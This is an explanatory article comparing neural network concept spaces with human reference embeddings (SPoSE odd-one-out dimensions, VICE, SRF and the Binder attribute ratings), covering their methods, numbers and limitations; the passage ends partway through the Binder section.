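# Comparing neural network concept spaces with human similarity and feature-rating embeddings

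## What is being compared, and why

A concept space is a set of vectors, one for each concept, in which closer vectors represent more similar concepts. Psychologists build concept spaces from people's judgements about objects and words. Artificial neural networks develop them while learning to label images or predict text. Researchers in cognitive science and machine learning compare the two kinds of space to find out whether networks organise concepts as people do. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree.

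Studies often use two human data sets as the reference for a network's concept space. The first is a set of dimensions that the SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) method learns from millions of human choices about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. The second is the Binder attributes, which are 65 ratings for each word of how strongly it brings to mind particular kinds of experience, such as colour or pain.

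### Placing concepts by similarity

Someone might score a salmon, a cow and a spoon on how much each has to do with animals, food and metal, in that order. The salmon gets (2, 2, 0), the cow (3, 1, 0) and the spoon (0, 1, 3). These scores are invented, but the real spaces work the same way with more numbers per item. Each list of numbers is a vector, and an embedding is either one such list or the table of lists for a whole set of items. When the numbers are used as coordinates, the salmon is near the cow and the spoon is far from both.

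The simplest measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Salmon and cow give 2×3 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 8, salmon and spoon give 2, and cow and spoon give 1. A dot product also grows with the size of the numbers, so doubling every score of the cow would double its dot product with every other concept. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths (a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

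Both the dot product and cosine similarity are in use, and the choice between them matters. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SPoSE, uses the dot product so that two objects can be similar enough for people to pair them almost every time, whatever the third object. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page, which holds the Binder ratings, uses cosine similarity for its word neighbourhoods.

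A similarity matrix is a table of the similarities of every pair of items in one space. For the three invented vectors, with cosine similarity, it looks like this:

| | Salmon | Cow | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Cow | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Spoon | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The table no longer has columns for animals, food and metal. Researchers can therefore compare spaces with different numbers of columns, but they cannot tell from the table alone what the columns were.

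A network produces its vectors without anyone scoring anything. An image enters as pixel values and passes through layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector for that image. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used the activations from the 4,096-unit layer just before the output of VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A language model likewise turns each word into lists of activations, which change with the surrounding sentence.

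Word embeddings are an older and simpler kind of representation learned from text. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and FastText give each word a single fixed vector, which they learn from the words that appear near it. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "drink", so their vectors end up close together.

Nobody decides what the 4,096 positions stand for. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that if someone trains the same algorithm twice on the same data from random starting values, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions in the two results, but its relations to "kitten" and "truck" will carry over. On this view, a single coordinate means nothing on its own, because the information about an item lies in its relations to the other items.

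Representing each concept as a fixed point is a simplification on the human side too. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Tversky's 1977 objection that human similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. A dot product is symmetric, so it cannot represent the asymmetry. Context is easier to account for. Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances in a space can predict judgements very well if each dimension is weighted to suit the context. The odd-one-out task provides a little context through the third object. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

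People also disagree with one another, which limits the score any model can reach. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If 17 of 25 people leave out the spoon and the other 8 leave out the cow, a model does best by always answering "spoon", which is right 68 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.3 per cent, using the 614 triplets that kept at least 20 answers after quality control. Their model scored 63.7 per cent and guessing would score 33.3, so the model covered almost nine tenths of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

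The ceiling depends on what counts as noise. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, found a ceiling of about 68 per cent across people but 86 per cent when the same person saw the same triplet again. The second figure is an upper bound, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, much of the "noise" probably reflects real differences between people, which a single pooled human space averages away.

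### Two human references

SPoSE infers dimensions from people's choices. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, using photographs of 1,854 nameable objects from the THINGS database, and SPoSE found 66 dimensions in these data. People then named each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Some dimensions are categories, such as animals, while others concern material (metal, wood) or appearance (red, round). The dimensions are meant to capture the properties people use to judge whether objects are alike. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) argue that similarity can stand in for mental representation because an object's similarity relations convey much of what people know about it and do with it.

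For the Binder attributes, by contrast, researchers chose the dimensions before collecting human ratings. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, objected to the usual practice of describing a bird by features such as wings and beak, because a wing is itself a concept that needs describing, and so on without end. They wanted components that are not concepts of the same kind, so they listed kinds of experience for which the brain probably has distinguishable processing systems, including sensory, motor, spatial, emotional and social ones. People then rated how strongly each applies to a word. The attribute Vision, for instance, stands for "something that you can easily see". The 535 rated words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. In the worked example in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological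 Features* (2026), "coffee" scores high on Taste and Smell, "dog" scores high on Sound and Biomotion (movement like that of a living thing), and both score high on Vision.

Zheng and colleagues objected that the Binder approach needs experts to fix the features in advance, that people cannot easily judge every feature by its salience, and that the ratings don't show which features matter for behaviour. SPoSE addresses the last point directly, since it keeps only dimensions that help to predict choices. But SPoSE covers only things that can be photographed, which excludes concepts such as "justice", whereas Binder and colleagues set out to cover abstract concepts and events as well as objects. SPoSE also captures only the knowledge that people use in the task.

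The learned dimensions also depend on the method used to find them. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes another method that produced 35 dimensions from the same 4.7 million choices, where SPoSE has 66. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) treats the published SPoSE embedding as a "ground-truth" human semantic space, which therefore seems a little strong. The embedding is a very good summary of one task, with one photograph per object.

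### What interpretability researchers want from the comparison

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by studying its internal states. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe much of this work as building bridges from a network's space to a smaller or conceptually simpler one that people can understand. A human concept space with named dimensions is an obvious candidate for that simpler space. If a researcher can translate 4,096 unlabelled activations into scores for "animal-related" or Taste, they can describe the network's space in terms that people's own judgements support.

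Recent work uses both references in this way. *SCRIBE* (2026) adopts the 65 Binder dimensions because they are interpretable, and extends them to words in context by using a language model as the annotator. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses SPoSE dimensions as the human standard for adjusting models that handle both images and text.

The other reason to compare the two spaces is that a poor fit in one region shows where a network groups things differently from people, which a test of overall accuracy can easily miss. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that vision networks represent food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects badly.

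Large language models also differ from people in the properties they list for abstract nouns. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what properties come to mind for each of 293 such nouns, as psychologists had earlier asked people. They sorted the replies into four categories (sensorimotor, internal state and emotion, social, verbal association) and, for each category, correlated how often models and people produced such properties across the nouns. The best model's correlation was about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. The models relied on word associations and produced too few properties related to feelings, and larger models did not do reliably better.

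Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions specified in advance, and the best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling. The Binder attributes are also ratings on dimensions specified in advance, so a model can do well on them and still make little use of those dimensions when they aren't mentioned.

### Same answers, same structure, same dimensions

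The claim that a neural network represents concepts as people do can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

"Same answers" means that the network responds as people do to the same questions. This is easy to test on the odd-one-out task by computing the similarities between the three items' vectors and counting the item outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. "Same structure" means that the two similarity matrices agree, so that pairs which are close for people are close for the network. Researchers usually test this by correlating the matrices, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). "Same dimensions" is the most demanding claim, because it means that the network's space has, for example, an animal dimension on which objects score much as they do on the human one.

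Two systems can give the same answers even if their similarity structures differ. In the invented example, people leave out the spoon. A network with similarities of 0.50 for salmon and cow, 0.45 for salmon and spoon, and 0.10 for cow and spoon would leave it out too, although it places the salmon almost as close to the spoon as to the cow. Thousands of triplets narrow the possible structures considerably, because each choice constrains the order of the similarities, but the systems may also differ in how they get from representations to answers. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. Inferring a difference from different answers is safer, because the systems must then differ in their representations, in how they get from representation to answer, or in both.

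Two spaces can agree in structure and still have different dimensions. Rotating the animal and food axes of the example by 45 degrees moves the salmon to (2.83, 0, 0), the cow to (2.83, −1.41, 0) and the spoon to (0.71, 0.71, 3). Apart from rounding, the dot products are still 8, 2 and 1, so the similarity matrix is unchanged. But the first column now mixes animal with food, and the second is the difference between them. *Geometric Stability* (2026) notes that, in general, a comparison that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a space from its rotated copy. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question being asked. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, notes that treating rotated spaces as equal makes no sense where the axes already have meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". The SPoSE and Binder dimensions have meanings of this kind.

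For networks, it is an open question whether the axes mean anything. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting weights. The "convergent basis" hypothesis is that their individual units come to respond to similar things, while the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis is that they share only a geometry, with randomly rotated axes. Only a rotation-sensitive measure can distinguish between the two hypotheses.

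Two systems can also do the same job without having the same structure, so the claims can't be ranked by strength with "same structure" as the weakest. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows in simple settings that functionally equivalent networks can have qualitatively different similarity matrices. A low correlation between matrices therefore does not prove that two systems differ in what they can do.

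To compare VGG-16 with people, Mahner and colleagues had the network make 20 million odd-one-out choices, then used the same procedure to learn dimensions from those choices and from 4.7 million human ones. The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but many other pairs matched poorly, which the moderate overall figure doesn't show. Even a good match could be misleading, since the network's animal dimension gave very low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh.

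Mahner and colleagues then removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. People's choices depended mostly on dimensions that describe what a thing is, while VGG-16's depended more on dimensions that describe how it looks or that mix the two. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network and the people made the same choice based on different dimensions. VGG-16 dates from 2014, so these results may not hold for current models. The four other networks they examined also leaned towards visual dimensions, though CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, did so less.

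## How SPoSE turns odd-one-out choices into dimensions

SPoSE is a statistical model of how people choose the odd one out of three objects. People see three photographs side by side without captions, and the instructions tell them to focus on the objects but do not say what should make one odd. Leaving one object out amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair, so each answer gives a little evidence about similarity. Fitting SPoSE means finding object vectors that make the recorded answers as likely as possible.

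Similarity ratings would be simpler to collect, but Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) argue in *VICE* that people use rating scales differently, and that choosing the odd one out of three objects leaves little room for such differences. They also speculate that people matching candidates to a fixed reference object will judge them all by its most obvious feature, which is harder to do when comparing three pairs.

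### From vectors to choices

In SPoSE, each object has a vector of numbers that are zero or positive, so a number can stand for how much of some property the object has. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their vectors over p dimensions:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₚxⱼₚ

A property that both objects have adds to the similarity, and a property that only one of them has adds nothing. For a triplet i, j and k, the model turns the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the total:

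P(i and j stay together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

The model predicts probabilities because answers to the same triplet vary. Zheng and colleagues pooled the answers of many people, so the model does not separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

Suppose there are only three dimensions (food, animal and red, in that order), and that a strawberry scores (1.4, 0, 1.0), a fire engine (0, 0, 1.2) and a loaf of bread (1.2, 0, 0). These numbers are invented. The model then gives:

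| Pair that stays together | Dot product | Exponential | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and bread | 1.68 | 5.37 | 0.55 | Fire engine |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 1.20 | 3.32 | 0.34 | Bread |
| Fire engine and bread | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Strawberry |

The fire engine is the most likely odd one out, because being food links the strawberry to the bread more strongly than being red links it to the fire engine. But about a third of answers should pick the bread instead.

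If a dog that scores (0, 1.5, 0) replaces the bread, its dot products with the strawberry and the fire engine are both 0, because it shares no dimensions with them. The dog is then the odd one out with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1 + 1) = 0.62. The similarity between the strawberry and the fire engine is 1.2 in both triplets, so the probability changes only because their similarities to the third object change. This is a simpler account of context than Nosofsky's, in which the weights of the dimensions change.

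Zheng and colleagues describe how the same formula covers different kinds of triplet. If two objects belong to one category and the third doesn't, the number of dimensions they share usually decides the answer. Three objects from one category have mostly the same non-zero dimensions, so the answer depends on how high each object scores on them. If all three come from different categories, a minor property can decide the answer, such as two of the photographs being very red.

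### Learning the vectors

Nobody supplies the dimensions or the scores. For the 2023 data release, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data*, started with 90 columns of random numbers between 0 and 1 for the 1,854 objects, which makes 166,860 numbers that mean nothing yet. The algorithm takes the recorded choices in batches of 100, computes the three probabilities for each triplet, and adjusts the numbers a little to reduce a loss:

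Loss = −Σ log P(pair the person chose) + λ Σ |x|

The first sum, over triplets, is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gave a high probability to people's choices. If someone picks the fire engine as the odd one out in the example, the triplet adds −log 0.55, or about 0.59. Picking the bread adds 1.07, and picking the strawberry adds 2.27. If someone picks the bread, the algorithm raises the red scores of the strawberry and the fire engine and lowers the food scores of the strawberry and the bread, among other changes. One answer changes the scores very little, but each object appears in roughly 6,600 of the 4.1 million training triplets.

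The second sum is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the scores. A score stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the researchers choose it by testing several values on choices not used for fitting. Most scores shrink to zero or close to it, which is why the method's name includes "sparse". In the embedding of Zheng and colleagues, the median object has 14 non-zero scores out of 49, and no object has more than 29.

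The penalty also merges dimensions that nearly duplicate each other. If two objects both score 1 on each of two identical columns, the columns together contribute 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 to the similarity. A single column on which both objects score √2 contributes the same 2, but reduces each object's penalty from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared scores would be 2 either way, so it would not favor merging. Because SPoSE's penalty merges duplicates, starting with too many columns does little harm. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can also merge dimensions that are similar but distinct, though they doubt that any method could use the data to tell these apart.

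The non-negativity constraint and the penalty also fix the directions of the axes, which dot products alone cannot do because rotation leaves them unchanged. In the example, rotating the food and red axes by 45 degrees gives the bread a score of −0.85 on one of the new axes, which the non-negativity constraint rules out. It also raises the sum of the absolute scores, which the penalty keeps small, from 4.8 to about 5.4. SPoSE therefore has preferred axes, and it makes sense to ask what each one is about, although the preference comes from the two constraints and not from the choices.

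After training, many of the 90 columns are almost empty, and the researchers delete them. Zheng and colleagues dropped columns with an average score below 0.02. Hebart and colleagues dropped columns in which no object reached 0.1, then sorted the rest by total score.

### From 49 dimensions to 66

Zheng and colleagues used 1,450,119 choices and obtained 49 dimensions. In 2020 Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published the psychological study based on this work, *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, which used 1.46 million choices and also obtained 49 dimensions. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on that study, reports around 5,000 participants.

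The accuracy of the predictions had levelled off by then, but the number of dimensions was still rising with the amount of data. Before collecting more, Hebart and colleagues fitted the model to subsets of the old data, from 100,000 choices up to 1.4 million, and extended the resulting curve. It flattened at 67.5 dimensions (95 per cent confidence interval 62 to 75) and predicted about 66.5 for 4.5 to 5 million choices. They then collected more choices, bringing the total to 5.5 million, and discarded about 15 per cent of that total because it came from workers who answered too fast, too repetitively or with inconsistent personal details. The model fitted to the remaining 4.70 million choices had 66 dimensions, close to the prediction.

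The extra data did not make the model better at predicting choices overall. On triplets outside the training data, the new embedding was right 64.1 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for the old one. The noise ceilings for the new data were 67.7 and 68.7 per cent in two separate samples, and these are slightly too high because the calculation always counts the most common answer in the sample as correct. A model that makes the same predictions for everyone could therefore do only a little better.

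The new embedding was more detailed. Some dimensions that had mixed two properties, such as plant-related and green, split in two, and a dessert dimension appeared alongside the broader food one. Hebart and colleagues checked whether this helped with comparisons inside a category, using eight older sets of similarity judgements for categories such as animals, food and vehicles. The new embedding matched those judgements better in seven of the eight sets, with an average gain in correlation of 0.04. This improvement is small, and it hardly shows in the overall accuracy because random triplets rarely contain three animals or three vehicles.

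Zheng and colleagues also tested vectors derived from text on the same task. The best were 300-dimensional "synset" vectors, which combine word2vec embeddings with the dictionary-like database WordNet. They reached 49.3 per cent accuracy, about halfway between guessing and the ceiling. SPoSE had the advantage of being fitted to answers from this task. Both methods were 84.6 per cent accurate at sorting 318 objects into 23 categories by their nearest neighbour.

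The evidence on typicality is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues measured how typical an object is by taking the dot product of its vector and the average vector of its category, then compared this measure with published human ratings. The median correlation across nine categories was 0.55. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons and 0.67 for vehicles, but −0.14 for animals. Four of the nine correlations, including the one for animals, were not statistically significant. A high score on the animal dimension therefore isn't good evidence that an object is a very typical animal.

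### Why under half a per cent of the triplets can be enough

With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million choices cover 0.44 per cent of them. The 2020 study covered 0.14 per cent.

The model needs to learn how similar each pair of objects is, not the answer to each triplet separately. There are only 1.7 million pairs, and each triplet involves three of them. Hebart and colleagues arranged the sampling so that every pair appeared about equally often. Each pair appeared 8 times on average, nearly always with a different third object, and 98.5 per cent of pairs appeared at least 6 times.

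The vectors reduce the problem further. A table of 1,854 objects by 66 dimensions has 122,364 numbers, so there are over 30 training choices for each number. Because objects resemble one another, the model can also predict choices it has no data on. If people keep pairing beetles with ants and ants with wasps, the model will give all three high scores on the same dimensions, and it can then predict that beetles go with wasps even if nobody has compared them. Riesenhuber makes the same point when he describes the approach as a gamble that the mental space has far fewer dimensions than there are objects.

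Zheng and colleagues tested whether SPoSE could predict the similarity of objects it had never seen compared directly. They picked 48 objects, one from each of 48 common categories, and collected two or three answers for each of the 17,296 possible triplets. They then refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of the 48. Its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones, compared with 0.39 for the best text-based vectors. Accuracy on single triplets was lower than usual, at 59.2 per cent, which is unsurprising when no two objects in a triplet come from similar categories.

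Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that there are m objects and d dimensions, and that each score is rounded to one of k + 1 levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new triplets will be no more than ε above the error rate on the training triplets if the number of choices n satisfies

n ≥ (m d log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Most importantly, the number of choices required grows in proportion to the number of objects, while the number of possible triplets grows with its cube. The guarantee is loose. For 1,854 objects, 66 dimensions, five levels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it requires about 9.8 million choices, more than twice as many as Hebart and colleagues had. The accuracy on held-out triplets and the test with 48 objects are better evidence that the data were sufficient.

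In practice, SPoSE also needs a minimum amount of data. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained SPoSE on 5 per cent of the earlier data set, it did only slightly better than guessing. With 10 per cent, the results varied widely from run to run.

### Do the same dimensions come back, and who names them?

SPoSE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different dimensions. Zheng and colleagues ran it 12 times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, 39 of the dimensions in one run had a counterpart in another run that correlated at 0.8 or more. By this standard, about four fifths of the dimensions are stable, and the others depend partly on the starting numbers.

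Hebart and colleagues handled this by running the algorithm 72 times. For each dimension in each run, they found the most similar dimension in every other run and averaged the correlations. They then published the run with the highest average, which has 66 dimensions. Choosing the most typical run is sensible, but a researcher who finds that a network lacks one of these dimensions should first check how reliably that dimension appears in the human data.

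SPoSE produces each dimension as a column of numbers, which people then interpret and name. Zheng and colleagues tried to make this step objective with the CSLB norms, 5,929 properties that people had listed for 638 concepts. They predicted each SPoSE dimension from these properties and looked at which ones had the largest weights. "Made of metal" explained one dimension and "is red" another. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the properties explain a good part of a typical dimension but leave much of it unexplained.

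In the 2020 study, participants looked at the images and named the dimensions themselves, and Riesenhuber reports that their names were very consistent for most of the 49. In a stricter test from the same study, participants saw example images from the high and low ends of a dimension, with no label, and rated new objects along it. These ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects, which suggests that people can recognise and use the dimensions without being told what they are.

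The names of the current 66 dimensions are less well supported, because one author wrote them all after inspecting the images. The same person had labelled the original 49, mostly in agreement with participants, so the names are probably reasonable. Still, "animal-related" is one person's summary of a column of 1,854 values, so analyses that use the values are safer than ones that rely on the label.

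### VICE: a different prior

VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) keeps SPoSE's dot products, softmax and non-negative scores but replaces the L1 penalty. In Bayesian terms, a penalty is a prior, an assumption about which scores are likely before seeing the data. The L1 penalty corresponds to an exponential distribution, in which zero is the most likely score and larger scores become steadily less likely. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the scores SPoSE learned for its two most important dimensions had a different shape, with a sharp spike at zero and a wide, low spread of larger values.

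They therefore used a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes two normal distributions centred on zero:

p(x) = π N(0, σ²spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²slab)

Because the spike is narrow and the slab is wide, the model can treat whether a property applies to an object separately from how much it matters if it does. An L1 penalty ties the two together, so a penalty strong enough to push more of the small scores to zero may also shrink the large ones.

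VICE also learns a mean and a standard deviation for each score instead of a single number. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the score is, which allows a less arbitrary rule for pruning dimensions. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95 per cent probability of scoring above zero on it, after a correction for testing many objects at once. Training stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data.

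On the full earlier data set, VICE and SPoSE predicted choices about equally well, with accuracies of 63.8 and 63.7 per cent. VICE used 44 dimensions on average, compared with 52 for SPoSE under the same conditions. Its dimensions were also more reproducible, with 87 per cent recurring across runs at a correlation above 0.8, compared with 81 per cent for SPoSE. The prior matters more when data are scarce. VICE did clearly better with 5 or 10 per cent of the choices, and most laboratory studies are closer to that size than to millions of answers. In a set of choices about 36 foods, VICE produced 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16, with almost the same accuracy.

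### Factorising a similarity matrix instead

*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a method, SRF, that takes pairwise similarities as input instead of individual choices. If a pair of objects appeared in m triplets and people kept the two together in c of them, their similarity is (c + 1) / (m + 2). A pair kept together in 5 of 8 triplets gets 0.6. SRF then searches for a table W of non-negative scores, with one row per object, so that the dot products between rows are as close as possible to these similarities. It skips pairs that appeared in no triplet.

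Counting in this way discards the identity of the third object, which provides context for the choice, but this barely reduces predictive accuracy. SRF predicted 63.97 per cent of held-out choices from the 4.7 million, against 64.12 per cent for SPoSE, and its similarities for the 48 test objects correlated with human ones at 0.90. The averages seem to keep most of the information SPoSE could have used, because SPoSE uses the third object only as competition and each pair appeared with several different third objects.

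SRF has two practical advantages. It accepts any non-negative similarity matrix, including ones from ratings, brain recordings or network activations, so researchers can use the same procedure for people and machines. (To use SPoSE on a network, they must first have the network make odd-one-out choices, as Mahner and colleagues did with VGG-16.) SRF also chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities, fitting the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and keeping the number that best predicts the hidden ones. The entries of a similarity matrix constrain one another, so the visible ones can almost determine the hidden ones and make too many dimensions look good. To avoid this, the researchers thin out the matrix before the test.

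On the THINGS choices this procedure selected 35 dimensions. The main results from the three methods look like this:

| Method | Human choices | Dimensions | Accuracy | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| VICE | about 1.5 million | 44 on average | 63.8% | 67.3% |
| SPoSE (Hebart and colleagues) | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.1% | 67.7% |
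| SRF | 4.70 million | 35 | 64.0% | 67.7% |

### What the dimensions depend on

The table is evidence against treating 66 as a fact about the human mind. The number depends on the amount of data, the penalty and the pruning rule, and overall accuracy barely changes when it is nearly halved. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, found that the 66 dimensions correlate with one another, and that the variance along the underlying independent directions falls off gradually, following a power law, without dropping to zero. They expect that a method without the sparsity and positivity constraints would find structure well beyond 66 dimensions. The curve that flattened at 67.5 is therefore a finding about SPoSE with its usual settings. How much the number matters for a comparison with a network depends on the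 measure, since some measures match dimensions one by one and others use only the similarity matrix.

According to Riesenhuber, the 2020 study found that 6 to 11 dimensions per object were enough to achieve 95 to 99 per cent of the model's performance, and that these dimensions differed between objects.

Each object appears in a single photograph, so the embedding describes 1,854 images as much as 1,854 concepts. If the photograph for "car" shows a red car, redness will count towards the similarity of cars and strawberries. In *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with words instead of pictures, collecting 1.3 million choices about 1,388 nouns. They found 50 dimensions, and the resulting similarities correlated at 0.83 with those from the 49 image dimensions. Most of the structure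 therefore remained without pictures, but the colour and texture dimensions disappeared, and the few remaining visual dimensions concerned shape. A language model that lacks a "red" dimension may therefore differ from people looking at photographs but resemble people reading words.

SPoSE also produces a single space for all participants. MPI CBS's *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), a statement by the Max Planck institute where Hebart worked, gives the example of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. Some people leave out the koala because it is the only living thing, others the pretzel because the other two are fluffy, and others the doormat because it is made of inorganic material. Pooling these choices gives one set of scores that may not describe any individual. The participants were online workers, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the dimensions may reflect biases common in that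 population. They add that a chef might sort foods differently from other people.

The objects come from a list of nameable things in American English. Anything not on the list has no SPoSE vector unless someone predicts one from other data, such as word embeddings. A different list also gives different dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) used the same kind of judgement on 600 photographs of materials from 200 classes. The 1.8 million answers gave 36 dimensions, many of them about surface and texture, with names like "green" and "repetitive". For 2,372 adjectives, Muttenthaler and colleagues found about 21 dimensions.

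The task itself has an influence too. Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, compared eight ways of measuring similarity, with 100 online participants for each:

- pairwise ratings
- sorting into piles
- two tasks in which people arrange objects by similarity
- the odd-one-out task
- a sequential forced choice
- two speeded tasks, in which response times serve as the measure

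They compared the resulting similarities with one another and, for photographs of natural objects, with neural networks and a semantic embedding. The response-time tasks mainly captured visual features and the sorting tasks mainly semantic ones, while choice tasks such as the odd-one-out captured both. Styrnal, Stoinski and colleagues specify in *The similarity of similarity*, which describes the same comparison, that the natural photographs came from THINGS, so the result is directly relevant to SPoSE. The differences between tasks were smaller for more abstract stimuli.

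The mix of visual and semantic dimensions in SPoSE therefore depends partly on the question people answered. If the same people had sorted the photographs into piles, colour and texture would probably have counted for less, and a network that relies on them would have seemed less similar to humans.

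## How the Binder attribute ratings are made

Researchers wrote a separate question for each dimension of the Binder space, and a word's score on that dimension is the average answer. What the space can represent therefore depends on which questions they chose and how they turned the answers into numbers. SPoSE instead learns its dimensions from answers to one general question.

### Choosing the attributes

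Binder and colleagues assumed that every kind of experience can contribute to a concept, including the passing of time and thinking itself. They narrowed the list of attributes by requiring each one to correspond to a brain system large enough for human brain imaging to distinguish from others. They do not claim that these systems are self-contained or that each is confined to one location.

This requirement settled many of the details. Motion and Biomotion are separate attributes because one brain region responds to visible movement in general and another to the movements of faces and bodies. There is no attribute for spinning or bouncing because the researchers knew of no large-scale division in the brain by type of movement. Colour is a single attribute because imaging cannot separate the tiny clusters of cells that respond most to particular colours, and because cultures divide the spectrum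 differently. The Colour score measures how much colour matters to a concept, not which colour it is, so lemon and coffee should score about the same.

The full list looks like this:

| Domain | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | Colour, Shape, Fast, Face |
| Touch and bodily sensation | 5 | Temperature, Weight, Pain |
| Hearing | 7 | Loud, Music, Speech |
| Taste and smell | 2 | Taste, Smell |
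| Motor | 4 | Upper Limb, Practice |
| Space and number | 7 | Landmark, Path, Near |
| Time | 4 | Duration, Long |
| Cause | 2 | Caused, Consequential |
| Social | 4 | Human, Communication, Self |
| Cognition | 1 | Cognition |
| Emotion and evaluation | 10 | Happy, Fearful, Harm |
| Drive | 2 | Drive, Needs |
| Attention | 2 | Attention, Arousal |

The neuroscientific evidence is stronger for some attributes than for others. The brain regions that process colour, motion and faces are well studied, but Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the neural basis of information about time is not yet clear. They also found no one-to-one match between brain regions and particular feelings. For emotions, they included attributes from two competing theories, one with six basic emotions and the other with scales of pleasantness and arousal. "Brain-based" fairly describes how they chose the attributes,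 but it is too strong a claim about every item.

Binder and colleagues applied the same list of attributes to every word because they hypothesized that people learn all concepts through the same set of brain systems. "Law" therefore has a rating for Taste, and "comb" has one for Duration. Many such ratings are close to zero, but they let researchers compare objects, events and abstract ideas in one space.

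### From a question to a score

Of the 535 words, 242, including all the verbs and adjectives, came from an existing brain-research project that used mostly concrete concepts. Binder and colleagues added 293 nouns to include more abstract concepts and allow richer comparisons between categories. The 434 nouns in the full set name 275 concrete objects (including 30 animals and 20 musical instruments), 60 events such as "funeral" and "explosion", and 99 abstract things such as "law" and "envy".

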